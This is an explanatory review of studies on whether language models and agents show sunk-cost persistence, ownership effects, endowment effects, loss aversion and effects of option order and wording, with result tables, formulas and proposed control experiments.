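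*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a similar measure in a task where people tend to persist with goals they should abandon. It estimated how large the advantage of quitting had to be for each model to be as likely to quit as to persist. For an ideal player, this value is zero. Over 40 runs per model, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models ranged between extremes. Poor planning could also produce a nonzero value, and the models may have trained on the human data, which were public.

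All these scenarios describe the model's past in a few sentences. That may influence the model less than a long record of work would, and in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) most models did change strategy less readily after a series of failed searches.

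## Do working agents stick to a path because they have already taken it?

A working agent's context holds a long record of the searches it has run, the pages it has opened and the answers it has given. When it keeps pursuing a line of search that finds nothing useful, it may be doing so because of the effort it has already put in, as people do. It may also have no other lead, or be continuing a pattern in the text.

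### Ten searches down a dead end

For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu built small fictional worlds, including 200 for their experiment on dead ends. Each world consists of a couple of dozen very short documents, in which an agent has to find the answer to a question. The agent has one tool to search the documents and another to open one in full.

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A trail of four documents leads from the event to its curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, a firm irrelevant to the question.

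Xiao and Yu placed a fabricated record of ten earlier searches in the context of two groups of agents before they started work. In the dead-end version, the searches followed the committee trail and returned what the search tool would really have returned. The neutral version had the same layout and almost the same length, but its searches returned unrelated documents from the same world. A third group had no record. Every agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. A run counted as a switch if at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

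Let p₀ be the switch rate with no record, p_N the rate after the neutral record and p_D the rate after the dead-end record. The total effect of the dead-end record then splits into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the effect of having a long record in the context, whatever it contains, and the second is the effect of the dead-end content. For Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the switch rate fell from 100% to 87% with the neutral record and to 23.5% with the dead-end record. Length therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and content for the other 63.5. The other models always switched after the neutral record, so length alone had no effect on them.

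| Model | Switched after neutral record | Switched after dead-end record | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
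| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The drop is statistically clear for every model except MiniMax M2.5. (A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, did not take part because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool records.) Still, the agents other than Qwen3-Next usually left the trail. Qwen3-Next's switch rate had already fallen far after only two dead-end searches, which is hard to explain as reluctance to abandon a large amount of work.

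### A lead is also a reason to continue

The neutral record rules out length as the explanation, but the two records also differ in the leads they contain. The dead-end record includes a committee, a name and a firm to look into, and an agent may continue down that path simply to check them. An agent with the neutral record has learned nothing useful, so it goes back to the question, and from there every model readily finds the productive trail.

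The instructions pushed the same way. After the fabricated record, each agent read an instruction to continue its investigation "from where you left off". That sounds like an order to stay on the committee trail if the agent is already on it, but an agent whose record shows ten unrelated searches has no clear trail to continue.

The agent may also have failed to see that the committee documents did not lead to the answer, which would be a mistake about the present state. A snapshot control could test for this by stating that fact plainly in both records. An experimenter could also separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the work spent finding them by giving a fresh agent the same documents in one message, without any earlier searches. If that agent kept pursuing them just as often, the earlier work would not explain the persistence.

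An agent may also stick to a path by imitating its own earlier actions, since ten searches of one kind in the context may make an eleventh more likely. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent's own earlier text can mislead it over a much longer period. Their agents wrote down lessons from finished tasks and reused them in later ones. A wrong lesson can lead to wrong actions, and the agent can then draw the same wrong lesson again from the record of those actions.

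On simulated science experiments, an agent built on the model Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 9.4% of tasks with no memory, 20.0% with records of its past runs, and only 7.2% with both records and lessons. When it wrote fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it, it succeeded in 30.6%. But another model, Gemma 4 31B, did best on the same tasks with records and lessons together. An agent that repeats an error in this way is using bad information from its past.

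An agent may also respond differently to a fabricated record than to work it has done, so Xiao and Yu ran an exploratory version in which the agents did the work themselves. The search tool favoured the dead-end trail for the first five searches and then returned to normal. Among runs that reached a normal search, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in 49% and the other models in 78 to 99%.

But many runs ended before that point. Qwen3-Next made a normal search in only 25 of its 200 runs, and switched in 24 of those 25. In the other 175, the agent may have been persisting, or it may have settled for an answer too early. The experiment also had no neutral version for comparison, so it can't show whether an agent is more stubborn about work it has really done.

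### The first result on the page

An agent's history can affect what it does even before it has invested anything. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the agent had only three tool calls to answer a question such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Its first search always returned three documents, one naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one naming neither. The researchers changed only whether the right or the wrong name came first.

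Putting the wrong name first made the agents more likely to give it as their answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax M2.5, and was clear for nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, left too many responses empty to tell. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, so the agents had nothing to search for, order detectably affected only Qwen3-Next, by 7.5 points. This comparison is loose, because the agents in the search version saw short snippets and had to make a tool call to read more.

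The order seems to have affected the models differently. With the wrong name first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document with the right name in 58 runs and gave the wrong answer in none of them. In the 142 runs where it didn't open that document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer in 66% of those runs. Opus 5's errors apparently came from missing information, while MiniMax M2.5 made poor use of the information it had.

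There was no earlier work to stick to, so this is a presentation effect. In a longer task, it could easily be mistaken for persistence. If an agent happens to open a misleading page first, it will then search for the names on that page, and an observer who sees only the later searches may conclude that the agent is attached to its theory.

### Whose search was it?

If an agent stays on a path because of the work it has put in, it should leave it more readily when someone else did that work. Xiao and Yu tested this by rewriting the ten dead-end searches as a list, one line per search. The two versions of the record differed only in whether they presented the list as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant.

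The label made no detectable difference to any of the ten models, and for eight of them the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next's switch rate was 8 points lower when the work was someone else's. That is the opposite of what a sunk-cost effect predicts, though it may be due to chance (p = 0.056).

This null result is weaker evidence than it appears. For five of the models, the two versions differed by no more than one switch in 200 runs. That would happen if almost every run switched under both labels, leaving no room for ownership to have an effect. A list of notes may discourage switching less than a record of tool calls does. Qwen3-Next's result is more informative because its switch rate evidently had room to change, and the model showed no sign of favouring its own work.

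A related test supports the same conclusion. When a user suggested a wrong answer before the search began, accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models that Xiao and Yu could assess. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis first, no model became detectably less accurate, and GLM-5 improved. But the agents could only guess at the facts of a fictional world, so they may have had little reason to stick to their own hypotheses.

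Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, argue instead that models judge search results less objectively when their own query produced them, which they call inertia bias. Their benchmark, IBIS, contains real web search results for factual questions. Three human annotators agreed that in 245 cases the results were irrelevant and the agent should search again, and that in another 209 at least one result was worth opening.

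Each model received every case in two forms. In the first, its context contained a turn in which it appeared to have called the search tool, followed by the results. In the second, the user's message presented the same results as outside information. Both forms ended with the same reminder that the model could reject the results and search again. The table shows how often each model chose to open a page. These figures assume that every wrong answer was a wrong choice between opening a page and searching again.

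| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside information | Relevant results, own search | Relevant results, outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 13% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 18% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 41% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 75% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-max | 74% | 59% | 98% | 97% |

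When the search appeared to be its own, every model did worse on irrelevant results, by 14 to 39 points, and slightly better on relevant ones. The models opened more pages in both cases. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence of commitment to the query. It could equally be a general readiness to click, since opening more pages improves performance only when the results are relevant.

Signal detection theory, a tool from the study of perception, can separate readiness to click from the ability to tell good results from bad. The usual measure of that ability is:

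d′ = z(share of relevant results opened) − z(share of irrelevant results opened)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, d′ is about 2.4 whether or not the search is its own. For GPT-4.1, it is 1.2 when the search is its own and 1.3 when it isn't. These two models could tell relevant results from irrelevant ones almost equally well either way, but clicked more often after "their own" search. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, d′ is 1.6 for its own search and 2.1 otherwise, so it may also have been worse at telling the results apart after its own search. The figures are rough, because a model that opens 98% of relevant results has made only a handful of errors on them.

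A model may click more after its own search because it is committed to the query, but the way the search is presented could also explain the difference. When the search is presented as the model's own, the text looks like the middle of a web-browsing session, where the usual next step is to open a page. The other form looks like a user asking for an opinion about some results. A model that has learned from many browsing sessions could click more in the first form even if who wrote the query had no effect.

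Zhang and colleagues found that simple features of the results, such as snippet length, could not explain which cases changed. But their check didn't cover the format of the conversation, which differed in every case.

A third form of the test suggests that format matters a great deal. Models judged the relevance of the results in a separate prompt, with no record of a search by the model. GPT-4o rejected 72% of the irrelevant results in this form, compared with 25% when they arrived as outside information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected fewer in the separate prompt, 76% compared with 87%. Neither form presented the search as the model's own, so ownership cannot explain these differences. GPT-4o's difference of 47 percentage points is more than twice the size of its supposed inertia effect.

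Xiao and Yu changed only the label on the work, but they presented the work as a summary, which may be a weak way to make a model treat it as its own. Zhang and colleagues used a realistic record of the model's own action, but they changed the format too. The two studies also tested different models. A better experiment would keep the full record of tool calls in both conditions and tell the model in one of them, truthfully or not, that another model had made the calls. Until someone runs it, IBIS is good evidence that a record of a search makes models more likely to open a page, but weak evidence that they do so because the search was theirs.

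The distinction may not matter much to someone building an agent. Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent a separate filter that judged search results without seeing the agent's full history. On GAIA, a set of 165 practical research questions, the complete system solved 61.8%, compared with 59.4% without the filter, a gain of four questions.

### Keeping a first answer

The best evidence that ownership matters comes from a simpler task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half of the conditions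 the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With blank advice and a visible answer, it never changed its answer. With opposing advice, it changed its answer 85.0% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible.

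Seeing its earlier answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was not justified, because the model's confidence already matched its accuracy almost perfectly when the answer was hidden and it received no advice. The earlier answer added no information about the city, so the model seems to have counted the same evidence twice.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. If the model were just copying its earlier answer, it would keep a wrong answer as readily as a right one. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. It corrected the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its genuine answers in only 8.8%. To test whether the model simply favored anything written in its context over facts it had to recall, they invented the cities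 and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed fewer answers when they were visible (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%).

They also ran a version of the placebo history in which the first answer was attributed to another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Gemma departed from that answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Order and wording alone probably wouldn't make the effect depend on whose answer it was, so this is much better evidence of an ownership effect than IBIS provides.

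Still, the control changed the information about accuracy as well as the source of the answer. The prompt included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, but no such statement when the answer was Gemma's own. A sensible reader gives less weight to an answer from a source of unknown quality. A fairer control would attribute the answer to an identical copy of Gemma, which would be exactly as reliable. If Gemma then stuck to its own answer more than to its copy's, reliability could not be the reason.

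Even a clean ownership effect may not be a preference about the past. Gemma may wrongly believe that its earlier answer is fresh evidence about the city, or it may be willing to give a worse answer to stay consistent. The rise in confidence doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two answer letters, and either a mistaken belief or a wish to be consistent would raise the probability of the old letter. The client test could help, because a model placing a bet for someone who cares only about the city's true latitude would have no reason to stay consistent with its earlier answer. If it still chose that answer too often, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation.

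Whatever holds the model to its answer, it is easily overcome. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

So it should keep its answer. But when its answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have, on average. A reaction of that size here would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

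GPT-4o changed its answers even more readily after opposing advice. It changed only 0.7% of its visible answers when the advice was blank, but 84% when the advice opposed them, nearly as many as when the answers were hidden (88%). OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was closer to Gemma, changing 36% of visible answers and 82% of hidden ones after opposing advice. An agent can therefore keep its earlier answer when it gets no advice, yet abandon it when the advice disagrees.

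### When to abandon a half-full net

In the goal-persistence task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, switching goals means losing progress. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, but each net can hold only one kind of animal. Every turn brings a new offer of each kind. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while taking a different one empties the net first. The offers change gradually and sometimes jump, so emptying a half-full net can be the better choice.

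Suppose a net has room for 100 animals and already contains 60 crabs (the figures are invented). If the offers stay at 10 crabs or 20 fish a turn, finishing with crabs takes four turns and starting again with fish takes five, so the player should continue. If the fish offer jumps to 50, the fish take only two turns, and the player should switch. The 60 crabs matter in both cases because they are still in the net, which makes them part of the present state. A player who takes them into account is therefore not honouring a sunk cost.

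The persistence score (the advantage at which a player is as likely to quit as to persist) accounts for this because it comes from a forward-looking calculation. A positive score means the player persists too long.

| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
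| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

GPT-5 was more persistent than people. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, abandoned nets too soon and filled about half as many as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score because it abandoned a net in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

Similar scores can have different causes. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it did switch. Its score may reflect generally poor play more than any attachment to the net. Centaur's negative score may have a similar cause, since it often gave invalid answers and had to try again. A model would also seem to persist if it acted on an earlier offer in its log instead of the current one.

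Plain repetition is also a strong candidate explanation. The model sees a long list of its own choices in the run's log, and choosing the same animal again continues the list. In the study's main task, where players choose which potion to try to brew, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its previous choice 93% of the time, although only 7% of its attempts succeeded. People repeated theirs 54% of the time.

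Claude's favourite potion was always the first on the menu, which is a presentation effect. Menu order can't explain its behaviour in the fishing task, where the offers appeared in a new order every turn. Cutting the visible history of the potion task to as few as 12 turns had little effect on which potions the models chose. So the models don't seem to need a long history to repeat themselves, although 12 turns still contain plenty of past choices to imitate.

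No two players started with the same net but different histories, so the scores can't show whether it matters that a player filled the net itself. The task would be easy to adapt to test this. One copy of a model could collect 60 crabs over several turns, while another starts the game with 60 crabs already in its net. Both would see a plain statement of what the net contains and receive the same offers from then on. To control for repetition, a third copy could read a log in which another player collected the crabs. If the first copy needed a better offer of fish than the other two before it would switch, the difference would measure its attachment to its own catch.

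## Do models value things by ownership or by comparison?

A fisher's attachment to its own catch would be an example of the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. A person's willingness to accept is the lowest price at which she would sell, and her willingness to pay is the highest price at which she would buy. Someone shows the effect if she would pay at most $3 for a mug but, once given it, won't sell it for less than $7.

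### How a reference point blocks trades

The usual explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often whatever they have now. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, use the standard formula, where x is the change from the reference point:

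v(x) = x^σ if x ≥ 0
v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ if x < 0

Here λ is the strength of loss aversion, and a σ below 1 makes each extra dollar matter less than the one before. Suppose that σ = 1, λ = 2, and a mug and a pen are each worth $5 as a gain. Someone who holds the mug is offered the pen plus $1. She would gain 6 but lose the mug, which counts as −10, so she refuses. Someone who holds the pen refuses the mug plus $1 for the same reason. Both would refuse any bonus below $5. If they both assigned the same fixed values to the mug and the pen, they could not both refuse a bonus that exceeded the cost of trading.

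By the same formula, she would sell the mug for no less than $10, because losing it counts as −10, and would pay at most $2.50 to buy it, because each dollar spent counts as −2. With λ = 1, both prices would be $5.

These refusals don't require memory, because the agent can see what it is holding. Its past matters only if its reference point depends on more than what it currently holds. For example, a worker who took a pay cut last month may still treat the old salary as normal and turn down an offer that a colleague on the same pay would accept.

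### Coins and mugs

In an early test on a language model, *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of how long something had been owned. GPT-3.5 tended not to answer questions about money, so the researchers asked it to take the perspective of a coin collector who found a rare coin two years ago and an identical one today, and has agreed to give one of them to a museum. GPT-3.5 kept the coin found two years ago in 37 of 40 trials, and people kept it in 34 of 40.

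The collector owns both coins and only their pasts differ, so this is closer to a matched-state test than a comparison of buyers with sellers would be. But keeping the older coin cost nothing, so an indifferent agent could choose either. Sentimental value came up most often in GPT-3.5's answers, and it is a sensible guess about what a collector would feel. A better test would have the museum pay $100 more for the older coin and ask the model to decide for a dealer who only wants to make money.

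The 2024 set of bias tests from Malberg and colleagues also includes the endowment effect. At least some of the models showed it, but the tests' bias score doesn't measure a price.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models for prices directly. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just been given a new item, such as a plain white mug, and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the other, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would pay. Without any emotional prompting, selling prices were lower than buying prices in every model tested. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families and included reasoning and non-reasoning models.

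This is the reverse of the human pattern. Tak and colleagues suspected that the models took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried two more selling prompts on Qwen3-4B. In one, the model had bought the item and wanted to get rid of it. In the other, it had received the item as a gift and somebody wanted to buy it. They also tried to make the model sad or disgusted, either by telling it to feel that way or by adding to its internal activity a pattern linked to the emotion. The table shows average prices.

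| Condition | Buying price | Selling price | Selling to get rid of it | Selling a gift to a keen buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $7.89 | $5.17 | $3.84 | $4.13 |
| Told to feel sad | $7.44 | $4.45 | $3.75 | $4.59 |
| Told to feel disgust | $4.82 | $3.18 | $2.53 | $3.97 |
| Sadness added internally | $9.95 | $5.21 | $5.23 | $3.97 |
| Disgust added internally | $10.14 | $4.12 | $3.28 | $3.48 |

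The buying price is the highest in every row, so unloading an unwanted item can't explain the whole gap. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful name a price fair to the other side. Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. If a model estimates that mugs sell for $5 to $8, it may give the bottom of that range when asked for a minimum and the top when asked for a maximum.

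The reversal may be part of a wider pattern. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models on 30 bias problems with varying amounts of reasoning. Every model's average score showed a bias in the opposite direction from humans' at every reasoning budget, and the reasoning models were no less biased than their ordinary counterparts.

A dealer could easily exploit an agent that traded at Qwen3-4B's neutral prices by selling it a mug for $7.50 and buying it back for $5.50, making $2 each time. The human endowment effect instead makes people miss good trades. But nobody offered the model any trades, and it might well have refused to sell the mug for less than it had just paid.

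### Does the price of an imaginary mug measure a preference?

The model has no actual mug or money and doesn't drink coffee, so its answer could be an estimate of the shop price, a guess at what a person would say or a polite opening offer, rather than a preference of its own. The prices in the table also shift with small changes in the scenario. The neutral prices differ by about a dollar between the ordinary selling prompt and the one with a keen buyer, although both describe a gift.

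*Cash or Comfort?*, a 2025 study, gives another reason for doubt. It asked six models how much money would compensate for various inconveniences. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, four of the models began to accept at €1 to €5, GPT-4o did not accept until almost €150, and Mixtral refused every sum. A language model has no pain threshold of its own, so these figures probably reflect different guesses about people or different training in how to talk about harm.

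Inferring prices from choices avoids the words "minimum" and "maximum". Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, did this with models acting as travel assistants. In the simplest version of their method, the appeal of a hotel room is:

a × (1 if it has a view, 0 if not) − b × price

A statistical fit to many choices estimates a, the weight on a view, and b, the weight on each dollar of price. The implied value of a view is a/b. With invented figures of 0.6 for a and 0.02 per dollar for b, the assistant acts as if a view were worth $30. But an assistant is supposed to spend according to the traveller's tastes, so this may not be the value the model itself places on a view. Reusens and colleagues also gave models information about a user's past choices. A model that responds to this information may only be using it as evidence of what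 the user likes.

An experimenter could test for an endowment effect by offering owners and non-owners the same two outcomes. One copy of the agent would be given a mug and choose between keeping it and trading it for $6, while another would start with nothing and choose between receiving the mug and receiving $6. Neither would have to name a price. A better test would replace the mug with something the agent can use, such as one of two equally good search tools that it needs for its task. If copies randomly assigned either tool gave up useful credits to avoid swapping, it would be much harder to dismiss the result as the agent's guess about how human shoppers behave.

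### Choosing the poorer slot machine

An option's value can also depend on what an agent saw next to it while learning about it. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested this in five bandit tasks with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. One task had eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with these average payoffs:

| Pair | Poorer machine | Richer machine |
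|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $18 |
| 2 | $21 | $24 |
| 3 | $27 | $30 |
| 4 | $33 | $36 |

Actual payoffs varied around these averages by about a dollar. The model played each pair 15 times, in mixed order, and after every round the prompt listed what both machines had paid. In a transfer test afterward, the model chose once between the machines in each of the 28 possible pairings and saw no further results. The instructions were to win as much money as possible.

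The choices that show what a player has learned are between the winner of one pair and the loser of a higher-paying pair. The $18 machine nearly always beat its $15 partner, while the $21 machine nearly always lost to its $24 partner. A player who has learned how much each machine pays will choose the $21 machine, but one who has learned only which machines tend to win will choose the $18 machine and earn $3 less on average.

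Sixteen of the 28 pairings put a pair's winner against a pair's loser. The winner pays more in ten of them and the loser in six, so an ideal player picks the winner 62.5% of the time. The models picked it 72.1% of the time. In a second version, the prompt also stated how the two payoffs in each round compared, and the figure rose to 92.6%. Even if the models chose correctly in all ten pairings where the winner pays more, they must have picked the lower-paying machine in about a quarter of the other six choices in the first version and about 80% in the second.

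Hayes and colleagues described this behaviour with a formula for the value a model learns from a payoff:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute + ω × relative

The absolute part places the payoff on a scale from 0, the lowest payoff seen so far, to 1, the highest. The relative part does the same using only the payoffs in the current round, so the better of two machines gets 1 and the worse gets 0. If ω = 0, it makes no difference which machine another is paired with.

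If every machine paid exactly its average, the scale would run from $15 to $36. The $18 machine would have an absolute value of 3/21, or 1/7, and the $21 machine 6/21, or 2/7. Their learned values would then be:

$18 machine: (1 − ω)/7 + ω
$21 machine: 2(1 − ω)/7

The $18 machine scores higher whenever ω is greater than 1/8. Across all tasks and models, ω averaged 0.131 with the plain prompt, which makes the two machines almost equal (0.255 against 0.248). With the comparisons added, ω averaged 0.264, and the $18 machine scores much higher (0.37 against 0.21).

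The bias was statistically clear in two of the five tasks with the plain prompt and in four when the prompt included the comparisons. The comparisons raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.5% during training but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in the transfer test. The payoffs were already in the prompt, so the comparisons added no information, and a good part of the bias therefore comes from how the payoffs were presented.

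Gemma 7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, behaved similarly. It picked the pair's winner 61% of the time with the plain prompt, close to the ideal figure, and 91% of the time when the comparisons were added. Adding them also raised the share of units in its last layer that tracked relative value from 3% to 72%, and lowered the share that tracked absolute value from 19% to 2%.

### A mistaken value or a goal about the past?

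Suppose two copies of a model are shown the same machine paying the same amounts, but one copy is shown it beside a richer machine and the other beside a poorer one. If the copies later value it differently, their learned values depend on history, because the richer or poorer machine is no longer on offer and has no effect on what the shared machine will pay.

The models may choose an $18 machine over a $21 one because they misjudge its value, rather than because they want to play machines that used to win. A model that wanted past winners would still choose the $18 machine after seeing the averages, but one that had misjudged its value should switch. In an earlier study, Hayes and colleagues told models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing, and the bias almost disappeared. This is good evidence of a mistake, because the instruction did not change what the models were trying to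 achieve.

Part of the bias may come from uneven learning rather than comparison. In the fitted formulas, the models learned about three times as much from results that supported their earlier choices as from results that went against them. That favours machines they have often chosen, which are mostly the winners of their pairs. Still, in most tasks a formula with a relative term described the choices better than one without.

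These are old models, and newer ones may work out the averages instead. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles, with prompts that either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. The reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much the same way in either case, but the choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and of smaller open reasoning models, changed a lot. The experiment had no fixed pairs and no transfer test, so it doesn't show that the relative bias has gone. But a model that can turn a list of outcomes into an average has less need to rely on which machine usually won.

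### Are models averse to losses?

If loss aversion explains the endowment effect, the λ measured with gambles should also predict the mug prices. Under the simple formula above, the ratio of selling price to buying price is λ², so Qwen3-4B's neutral prices would require a λ of about 0.8, meaning that losses matter less than gains. But when Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 coin flips with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14, its λ was close to 1, which predicts equal prices. So the reversed mug prices probably have little to do with how the model weighs losses.

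It isn't clear how loss-averse people are either. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite three analyses of human experiments that put λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. They offered GPT-4o coin flips that paid $6 for a win and cost $2 to $10 for a loss, after showing it either the abstract of one of these papers or no abstract. If the model accepts a flip with a $4 loss but refuses one with a $5 loss, its λ is 1.35, the average of 6/4 and 6/5.

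GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without a paper, 1.79 after the abstract that reported the strongest loss aversion, and 1.04 after the one that reported the weakest. Qwen 2.5 72B's λ moved in the same direction, but only between 1.17 and 1.05. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the shift may come from following that instruction. Even so, λ is a poor measure of a settled preference when a single abstract can change it this much.

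The feelings models report also depend on context. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how they would feel about gaining or losing money. Their ratings followed a curve, but became nearly proportional to the amounts when the models could use comparative ratings as reference points. The reported feelings did not fully match the models' choices, so they are weak evidence about preferences.

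Prospect theory describes some models badly. Wang and colleagues fitted it to choices between lotteries by seven models, and the fit was unreliable for two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. For the other five, λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B to 4.00 for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 2.63 in an earlier study of people. Taken literally, a λ of 0.01 means that losing $100 matters a hundredth as much as winning $100, which is hard to believe of any agent that understood the question. Wang and colleagues also told the two reasoning-capable models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to calculate expected values, so the results may not show how those two models normally choose.

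An agent that maximises its expected payoff fits prospect theory with λ = 1 and no distortion of amounts or probabilities, so a good fit doesn't prove loss aversion. The leading reasoning models behaved roughly like this in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, so the theory predicted their choices almost perfectly. It predicted conversational models' choices less accurately, especially when they saw lists of outcomes.

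Ge and colleagues also point out that some experiments can't measure λ at all. If a choice involves only losses, the probability of picking one option depends on:

β × λ × (difference between the losses)

Here β is how decisively the agent acts on differences in value. An agent with λ = 2 and β = 1 chooses exactly as one with λ = 1 and β = 2 does. In one version of the analysis, the fitted λ for several reasoning models was 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed.

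Most of these gambles set the reference point at zero, so they don't show whether a model's past can move it. A classic pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky moves it by changing how much you have already been given. In one, you have been given $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, you have been given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first question and the gamble in the second.

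Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put this pair and five other questions about preferences to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about probability and evidence, by contrast, larger and newer models were more often right.

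A model that switches from safe to risky here ranks the same final sums differently depending on the first gift. The switch could reflect a preference about how the money arrived, but one question is also worded in terms of gains and the other in terms of losses, and both appear in many textbooks. An experimenter could separate the gift from the wording by describing the options as final sums in both questions and changing only the record of what the model had received. If the switch disappeared, the words "win" and "lose" would be the more likely cause.

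## Do the order and wording of options change what a model chooses?

A presentation effect can come from swapping "win" for "lose" while the final sums stay the same, or from listing the same options in a different order. An effect of order is easy to confuse with an effect of history.

Suppose a model is choosing between the Harbour Hotel and the Garden Hotel for a traveller. The menu may list either hotel first, the user may ask about hotels before or after flights, and the traveller may have stayed at the two hotels in either order. Only the order of the stays is part of the situation's history. Rearranging the menu or the questions doesn't change the traveller, the rooms or the prices.

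Menu order can still ruin a test of preferences. For example, a model that always picks the first option has no preference about A, B or the past. But if every offer lists "swap" before "keep", it will pay to swap A for B and then pay to swap back, as if it had no consistent ranking. If every offer lists "keep" first, it will refuse both swaps, even for a bonus, and look attached to whatever it holds.

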